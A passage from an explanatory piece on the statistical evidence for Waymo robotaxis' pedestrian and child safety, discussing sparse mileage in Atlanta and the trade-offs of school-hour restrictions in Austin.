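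Expansion to a new city raises the same problem. Teoh and colleagues warn that Waymo's results may not apply in places where it doesn't yet operate. In Atlanta, one of its newer cities, the company had driven 8.6 million miles by the end of June. Human drivers, at their average rate across Waymo's cities, would have had about three crashes that injured a pedestrian over that distance. Even if Waymo had no such crashes there, that would be only weak evidence of an improvement for pedestrians of all ages, and almost no evidence of one for children.

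Restrictions can also put children at greater risk. If Waymo had agreed to keep its cars off the road in Austin when children were travelling to and from school, people would have driven some of those trips instead. The restriction would have made children safer only if Waymo's cars were more dangerous to them than those drivers. Waymo's cars may well have been more dangerous around stopped school buses, where they had a known fault. For other streets near schools, nobody has published a comparison of the risks to children.
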